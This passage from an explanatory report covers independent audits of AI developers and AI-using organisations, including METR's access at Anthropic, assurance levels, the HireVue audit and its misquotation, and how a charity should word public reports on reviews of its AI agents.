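Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise, though with only one evaluator so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on such risks.

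Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms seem to have taken some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, and a source later said that Anthropic had become more open.

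Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Only METR is in the highest, and other evaluators get much less. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Evaluators must also hold no shares in the company, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

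METR has already published a report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development. NPR says the report has prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. Anthropic had described some of this acceleration itself, so the report is only modest evidence that METR can publish what the company would rather not disclose. Publishing a finding that Anthropic had denied would be stronger evidence.

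Anthropic compares METR's staff to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures refined over decades. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell's firm might benefit from a larger market for such work, but the charity's two reviewers would recognise the problem. The comparison also fails because a bank can't ask its inspectors to leave, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement, a difference Krell doesn't mention.

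### Four levels of assurance

Donors and the public need a short way to tell these arrangements apart. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading AI companies. The level depends on how much of the company the auditor examined and how much she had to take on trust.

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular AI system. The paper describes this level as the best of current practice in early 2026 and recommends it as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. The paper sets this level as a near-term goal for the companies with the most capable models.

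At levels 3 and 4, auditors would take still less on trust. At level 4, they could rule out deception by the company about anything important. Brundage and colleagues say neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and propose research and trials to change that. Much of this work concerns the same problem as the fourth column of Ghanem and Al-Bander's table, since an auditor can't rule out deception while the company can rewrite its own logs.

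On this scale, OpenAI's pilots look like level 1 with unusually good access. Each examines a narrow subject rather than the whole company. METR's work at Anthropic is nearer to level 2, because it covers the company's practices and incidents as well as its models.

The scale was built for companies that train frontier models, so the example charity should not advertise a level. It can still apply the scale's underlying question by asking its reviewers to list everything they accepted without checking. Once the charity has improved its records, that list might include the supplier's word that the agent's software logs every tool call, and the staff's word that nobody answers applicants from a personal phone. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. If the charity's supplier replaces the model a week after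 the review, the conclusions about the old model's accuracy should lapse that day.

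## How to word the public report

Most donors will never open the reviewers' report. They will read a sentence or two about it, written by the example charity's staff, on the charity's website or in an appeal. Even a careful review can mislead people if its wording makes it easy for the charity or a hurried journalist to claim more than the reviewers found.

### Keeping the charity's account separate

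The charity's annual report might say, "Our agents answered 36,000 enquiries this year, 96 per cent of users were satisfied, and two independent experts reviewed our work." Every part may be true, but many readers will assume that the experts checked the 96 per cent figure, even though the experts never saw the survey.

The charity should describe its agents and defend its record in one document, and the reviewers should sign a separate one that contains only what they examined, found and recommend. If both must go in one file, every page should name its author. In its 2018 report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel printed the company's self-assessment against 12 principles the panel had drawn up. The heading made clear whose words they were, but someone who arrived at a later page from a search engine would read that the company replied to every email from patients and others,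 and could easily mistake this for the panel's finding.

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the main international standard for checking claims other than past financial results. If a client includes an accountant's report in a longer document, the standard requires the accountant to read the rest and raise any material inconsistency with the client. The charity's reviewers should likewise see every web page or appeal that mentions them before it is published.

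### What accountants mean by assurance

The same standard defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, an accountant does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the charity complied with its standard in all material respects." For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk and words the conclusion negatively, such as "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the charity broke its standard." Neither level corresponds to a percentage, and limited assurance can range from slightly more than trivial to just short of reasonable assurance.

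The negative form is easy to abuse. A reviewer who found no fault in three transcripts could truthfully write that nothing had come to her attention, although that result is compatible with a fault rate of up to 63 per cent. The IAASB therefore requires accountants to do enough work for the assurance to be meaningful, summarise that work, and warn readers that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Readers don't get these protections if a reviewer uses the phrase without following the rules.

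Auditors use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what they mean and what readers understand. For example, a donor may read an accountant's statement that "nothing has come to our attention" as "nothing is wrong". The Accountant reported that the IAASB planned guidance to help readers understand the two levels of assurance, which suggests that the board did not expect the wording to be clear enough on its own.

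A client's summary can overstate the result of an audit. Harver, which now owns the Pymetrics hiring games, told job candidates that an outside audit had indicated "compliance with bias audit requirements, ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". Complying with audit requirements does not establish that a tool is fair. New York City's hiring law, for example, sets no pass mark, so a tool with poor results could still comply.

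### Why most ethics reviews should claim neither level

People who are not accountants may use ISAE 3000, but they must follow ethics and quality-control rules at least as demanding as those for accountancy firms. Two people working three days a quarter are unlikely to have such a quality-control system. They also need sufficient evidence and suitable criteria, so they can't use any vague clauses in the charity's standard as criteria.

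Claiming to have followed part of ISAE 3000 would be worse than not mentioning the standard. The IAASB warns that vague phrases such as "by reference to ISAE 3000" may mislead readers.

The charity's review is closer to what accountants call agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountants carry out specified checks and report the facts without drawing an overall conclusion. An example of such a finding is "We read 300 transcripts and found a material fault in three." The main difference is that the charity's reviewers choose their own checks.

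The word "review" can cause confusion, because accountants use it for a limited-assurance check of financial statements. The IAASB tells them not to use "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in a report that provides no assurance. The charity can still use the word, since most donors know only its everyday meaning, but the first page should include this warning: "This is not an audit or an assurance report. We give no overall opinion on the charity."

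A charity whose funder insists on assurance could buy it for one narrow claim. An accountancy firm might give reasonable assurance that the charity answered every complaint within ten working days, without giving a view on how its agents treat applicants. Broader claims would probably require specialists in AI or ethics. IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on using outside experts for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

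### How HireVue described its audit

HireVue sells software that employers use to interview and score job applicants. In 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American nonprofit, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reports that HireVue denied doing anything illegal but stopped using applicants' facial expressions partly because of such criticism.

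In spring 2020, the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) audited one use of HireVue's software. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the software used recorded answers and games to score students and other early-career applicants on eight qualities, such as adaptability. The highest scorers got an interview, the lowest were rejected, and a person considered the rest. The auditors read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client, a researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They did not examine the code or training data, although HireVue told The Markup that it had not restricted their access (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021).

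The audit did uncover a problem. HireVue was sending about 5 per cent of videos to human scorers because they contained too little for the software to assess. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers. HireVue then let the software score short answers, which closed the gap in referrals. ORCAA does not report whether those candidates did better or worse as a result.

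ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It added that its review was not a comprehensive audit, that the use it examined might not represent HireVue's business, and that it had accepted HireVue's word about which improvements were complete.

HireVue (2021) quoted the conclusion in a press release and called the audited assessment "a representative use case". The release did say that the audit covered early-career hiring, and HireVue pointed this out when critics accused it of a publicity stunt. HireVue also said that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use, and that they had together chosen a use that overlapped substantially with what most candidates experienced. That may be true, but it doesn't justify calling the assessment representative when the auditor had written the opposite.

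Readers could not easily check the claim. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that they had to sign a legal agreement before opening the eight-page report. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), on the auditor's own website, directed readers to HireVue for a copy. Cathy O'Neil, ORCAA's founder, was best placed to correct HireVue's description of the audit, but she told The Markup that she could not comment on it. HireVue could therefore describe the audit as it liked.

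In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Alex Engler wrote that HireVue had misrepresented the audit. He contrasted it with the audit of Pymetrics, whose auditors had kept the right to publish. The legal agreement seems to have been dropped by April 2022, when HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* reported that readers could download the full report. HR Brew mentioned the audit's narrow scope but wrote that HireVue had "passed", although ORCAA's report gives no pass or fail verdict.

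ORCAA made the misuse easier by writing "work as advertised", which sounds like an endorsement and which HireVue could quote without the caveats elsewhere in the report. ORCAA could have put the caveats in the same sentence: "In the one use we examined, and relying on HireVue's own documents, we found that the assessments met the legal test for fair hiring." It also praised its client, writing that a voluntary audit was evidence that HireVue "cares about issues of fairness and bias". The charity's reviewers should not praise its intentions in their report, because a fundraiser will quote that praise first.

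### What the report must contain

The following wording for the example charity assumes that the reviewers drew a simple random sample.

| The reviewers should state | Example |
|---|---|
| The standard | "We used version 3 of the charity's conduct standard, which the charity wrote. It does not define income." |
| The period | "This report covers tasks that began between 1 July and 30 September." |
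| The agents and models | "The charity used three agents. The supplier replaced the screening agent's model on 2 September." |
| The population | "The list contained 12,000 tasks, including 35 that crashed. It excluded 14 test runs by staff." |
| The sample | "We drew 300 tasks ourselves with a random-number program and received every transcript the next day." |
| The faults | "We found three material faults. The screening agent misread two bank statements, and the enquiry agent gave one person the wrong deadline." |
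| What they did not examine, or could not get | "We asked for the supplier's error logs and did not receive them. We did not examine decisions by staff." |
| Who chose and paid them | "Local advice agencies proposed six people, and the trustees drew two by lot. The charity pays each of us £3,000 a year." |
| Conflicts of interest | "One of us worked with the founder until 2019. The other handled everything the founder decided." |
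| Earlier recommendations | "Of the seven recommendations we have made since January, four remain open. We list them on page 4." |
| The organisation's reply | "The charity's reply begins on page 6. We have not edited it." |

The reviewers need not follow this order, and should put the worst finding first. Suppose a targeted search reveals that the screening agent wrongly rejected forty households. That is one in 60 of the 2,400 applications, which is the figure an applicant would want to know. The charity could also truthfully claim that 99.7 per cent of its 12,000 tasks were unaffected, because most of those tasks are enquiries.

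### How the list compares with official requirements

California's AB 1405 and the EU's Digital Services Act specify what outside auditors must report. Australia's standard for AI transparency statements and the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard instead require many public bodies to describe their own use of AI.

| | AB 1405 | Digital Services Act | Australian statement | UK record |
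|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The auditor | The auditor | The government agency | The public body |
| Who receives it | The client | Regulators, and the public after redactions | The public | The public, with some exemptions |
| What it concludes | Whether the client followed its own safety standards | "Positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" | No outside conclusion | No outside conclusion |
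| Limits of the check | The auditor must describe them | The auditor must explain what it could not audit | No outside check | No outside check |
| Recommendations | Remedies for any deficiencies | Changes and a timetable, unless the opinion is positive | None | None |
| The client's reply | Not among the listed contents | A separate report within a month | None | None |

Mondaq adds that a report under AB 1405 must include its scope, objectives, results and supporting documents, and a signed and dated statement of compliance. The list does not include who chose the auditor or how much the auditor was paid. According to the legislature's summary on CalMatters, the auditor must give the report to the client, but the summary mentions no duty to publish it. A company could therefore meet these requirements and give the public only a press release.

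The European law is a better model. It requires auditors to declare their interests, describe their methods and explain any gaps, and it requires platforms to publish the report. But the three overall opinions it allows suit legal obligations better than ethical conduct. "Positive with comments" would poorly describe a fund that had treated most people well but wrongly rejected forty households, so the charity's reviewers should report findings clause by clause and give no overall grade.

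The two public-sector standards are useful models for the charity's report. Australian agencies must publish a statement explaining why they use AI, where it may significantly affect people without a human checking first, and how they monitor it and protect the public. They must update this statement at least once a year. The UK standard asks for a separate record of each tool, covering its owner, purpose, data and risks, and the part people play in its decisions. The charity should follow the UK standard, because a general statement about "our use of AI" could hide the difference between an agent that gives out opening hours and one that refuses people money.

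### Four sentences to rewrite

The charity's fundraiser might want to call it "independently verified as ethical". No reviewer can verify that, and the phrase doesn't tell a donor what anyone checked. A better version would be:

> Two outside reviewers read 300 tasks chosen at random from the 12,000 our agents did between July and September, and found material faults in three. The true rate is probably between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent, or about 25 to 350 tasks, and could be higher if the reviewers missed any faults. The reviewers did not test how the agents would respond to fraud.

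If the reviewers drew separate samples of enquiries, applications and donor messages, they should give a figure for each. The passage is too long for a banner, so the banner could read "See what two outside reviewers found" and link to the full passage.

"Reviewers found no evidence that our AI harmed anyone" may be true only because nobody looked. The charity should describe how the reviewers looked for harm:

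> The reviewers phoned six applicants our agent had rejected. One had taken out a high-interest loan to pay for heating. The reviewers do not know what happened to the other people we rejected.

The director may notice that the reviewers found six faults in spring and three in summer, and write "Our agents now make half as many mistakes." With samples of 300, a gap that wide is common even when nothing has changed. The charity could write:

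> The reviewers found six faults in 300 tasks in spring and three in 300 in summer. This difference could easily be due to chance, so we cannot yet tell whether our agents have improved.

"We have accepted all the reviewers' recommendations" is the hardest of the four to object to, because it sounds modest. But a charity can accept a recommendation without doing anything about it. Donors need to know what it has done:

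> The reviewers have made seven recommendations since January. We have completed three, and they have checked two of those. We are working on two more and have not started one. We rejected the remaining one, to stop counting relatives' loans as income, because we think the change would exhaust the fund by February.

### Publishing, redacting and protecting applicants

The reviewers should publish the report on a website the charity does not control, on a date they announced before starting work. Otherwise, the charity could delay a bad report until after its winter appeal. The contract should also let the reviewers publicly correct any misleading description of their findings. O'Neil would not have had to stay silent if her contract had allowed this.

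The charity gets five working days to check the draft for factual errors and breaches of privacy. Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies demanded to see them before publication. Her caution is understandable, but the charity has no veto over the report. The reviewers should then tell readers what changed: "The charity saw a draft on 12 October and asked for four changes. We made two, both to correct dates."

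A redaction should be visible and come with an explanation. The reviewers might write: "The charity removed two sentences here because they describe how to get past its fraud checks. We agree with the removal, and it does not affect our findings." If they disagree, they should say so. If a finding depends on the missing text, they should tell readers that the finding cannot be checked from the public report. European law lets platforms remove confidential information from published audits, but requires them to send regulators the full text and their reasons. The charity has no equivalent regulator, so the reviewers should send the full version to all its trustees. Otherwise, a director could hide bad news from the board as well as the public. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, its full report goes to a board committee, which reduces this risk.

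Removing an applicant's name is seldom enough to protect their identity. In a small town, "a father of four who lost his job at the bakery in August" identifies him to his neighbours. The UK's data protection regulator suggests asking whether a "motivated intruder", someone with ordinary skills who is determined to find out, could identify the person. The reviewers should also consider relatives and neighbours, who already know far more. The report can usually leave out the job, the month and the number of children without weakening the finding. If the story makes no sense without such details, the reviewers need the applicant's permission. The charity should not ask for it, because an applicant who hopes to apply again may find it hard to refuse.

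Staff are easy to identify too, since a small charity has only one operations manager. The reviewers should describe the faulty instruction and say who approved that kind of instruction, but they rarely need to say who typed it.

If the charity wants a badge for its website, the badge should link to the full report, show the dates the report covers and be removed when the next report is published. The IAASB's rules similarly allow accountants to use a symbol to report their conclusion only if the written report is readily available, for example through a link.

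### When wording becomes a legal problem

American law prohibits deceptive claims about products, including those that use AI. In its complaint about HireVue, EPIC argued that a company deceives consumers by making a claim without a "reasonable basis", even if nobody can prove it false. In December 2024, the FTC accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software was free of gender and racial bias. The company settled under an order that requires competent testing before it makes such claims. An audit could provide a reasonable basis only for claims about what the auditor tested.

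The FTC has little power over genuine charities, and the example charity appears to be British. British advertising rules require charities as well as companies to hold documentary evidence before they make a claim the public would regard as objective. The fundraising code also forbids charities to mislead donors by exaggerating or leaving things out. "Independently verified as ethical" would be hard to defend under either the advertising rules or the code. Consumer protection law may also apply if the charity sells goods or services.

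An audit may also be used in court. Mondaq reports that under California's SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI model. Reviewers should therefore expect a lawyer to ask what evidence supported each sentence in their report.

Fear of lawsuits also discourages organisations from seeking reviews. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers worried that an audit would find a problem the company couldn't fix and could no longer claim not to know about. A charity may have the same worry, but the problem would harm its applicants whether or not anyone wrote it down.

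### Whether publishing is ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical activity that makes an organisation look responsible without changing what it does. A published review can serve this purpose well when the organisation picks an easy subject, receives a careful report and quotes the most favourable sentence. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who audits algorithms, told The Markup that even a good audit may not lead to accountability.

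Organisations can also decline to publish. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, but the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them, so outsiders can't tell which ones were breaking it. If organisations with bad results tend not to publish them, the published audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is.

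Defenders of publication reply that even partial disclosure gives outsiders something to check. Critics could compare HireVue's press release with ORCAA's report, which let them show that HireVue had misused the word "representative". Brookings contrasts this with Amazon, which found that its tool for assessing CVs was biased against women and eventually abandoned it, but told nobody. The public learned about the bias a few years later from a Reuters journalist. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, also argues that published audits give job applicants important information.

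The defenders are right about HireVue, but their argument depends on somebody reading the report closely. National journalists had a reason to examine a company that screened applicants for Walmart and Goldman Sachs. Hardly anyone will examine a hardship fund that closely. The charity should send each report to local advice agencies, some of whose clients it rejects, and invite the agencies to reply in public.

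The strongest evidence that publication can change conduct comes from facial analysis software. In 2018, *Gender Shades* showed that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Microsoft's error rate for these women had fallen from about 21 per cent to under 2, and IBM's from about 35 to 17. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of about 31 and 23 per cent for the same group. This comparison suggests that public criticism helped, although the companies may have tuned their products to the test. Buolamwini had led the first study, so she was partly assessing the influence of her own work.

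Those researchers worked without the companies' permission and attracted worldwide attention, neither of which is true of an invited review. Evidence about gentler pressure is weaker. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social impact, coordinates investors who ask technology companies to publish ethical principles for AI. Its *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) reports that within about 18 months, 19 of the 44 companies it first approached had published such principles. Some said the campaign had prompted or hastened their decision. But among the 200 companies the alliance tracks, the number with principles rose from 33 in 2021 to 71 in 2024, so some of the 19 would probably have published anyway. The campaign also found few details of how companies put their principles into practice, so it is evidently easier to persuade a company to publish than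 to find out whether it behaves differently.

HireVue later commissioned a broader audit. According to HrTech Cube, a second firm began checking HireVue's software in January 2023 for bias by race and gender across several job levels and uses. The audit was meant to satisfy New York's new law, though the earlier criticism may also have encouraged it.

No one seems to have compared organisations that publish ethics reviews of their AI agents with similar ones that don't. But the facial analysis case suggests that a finding is hardest to ignore when it identifies a specific failure that someone can measure again, such as the share of rejection letters that don't explain how to appeal.
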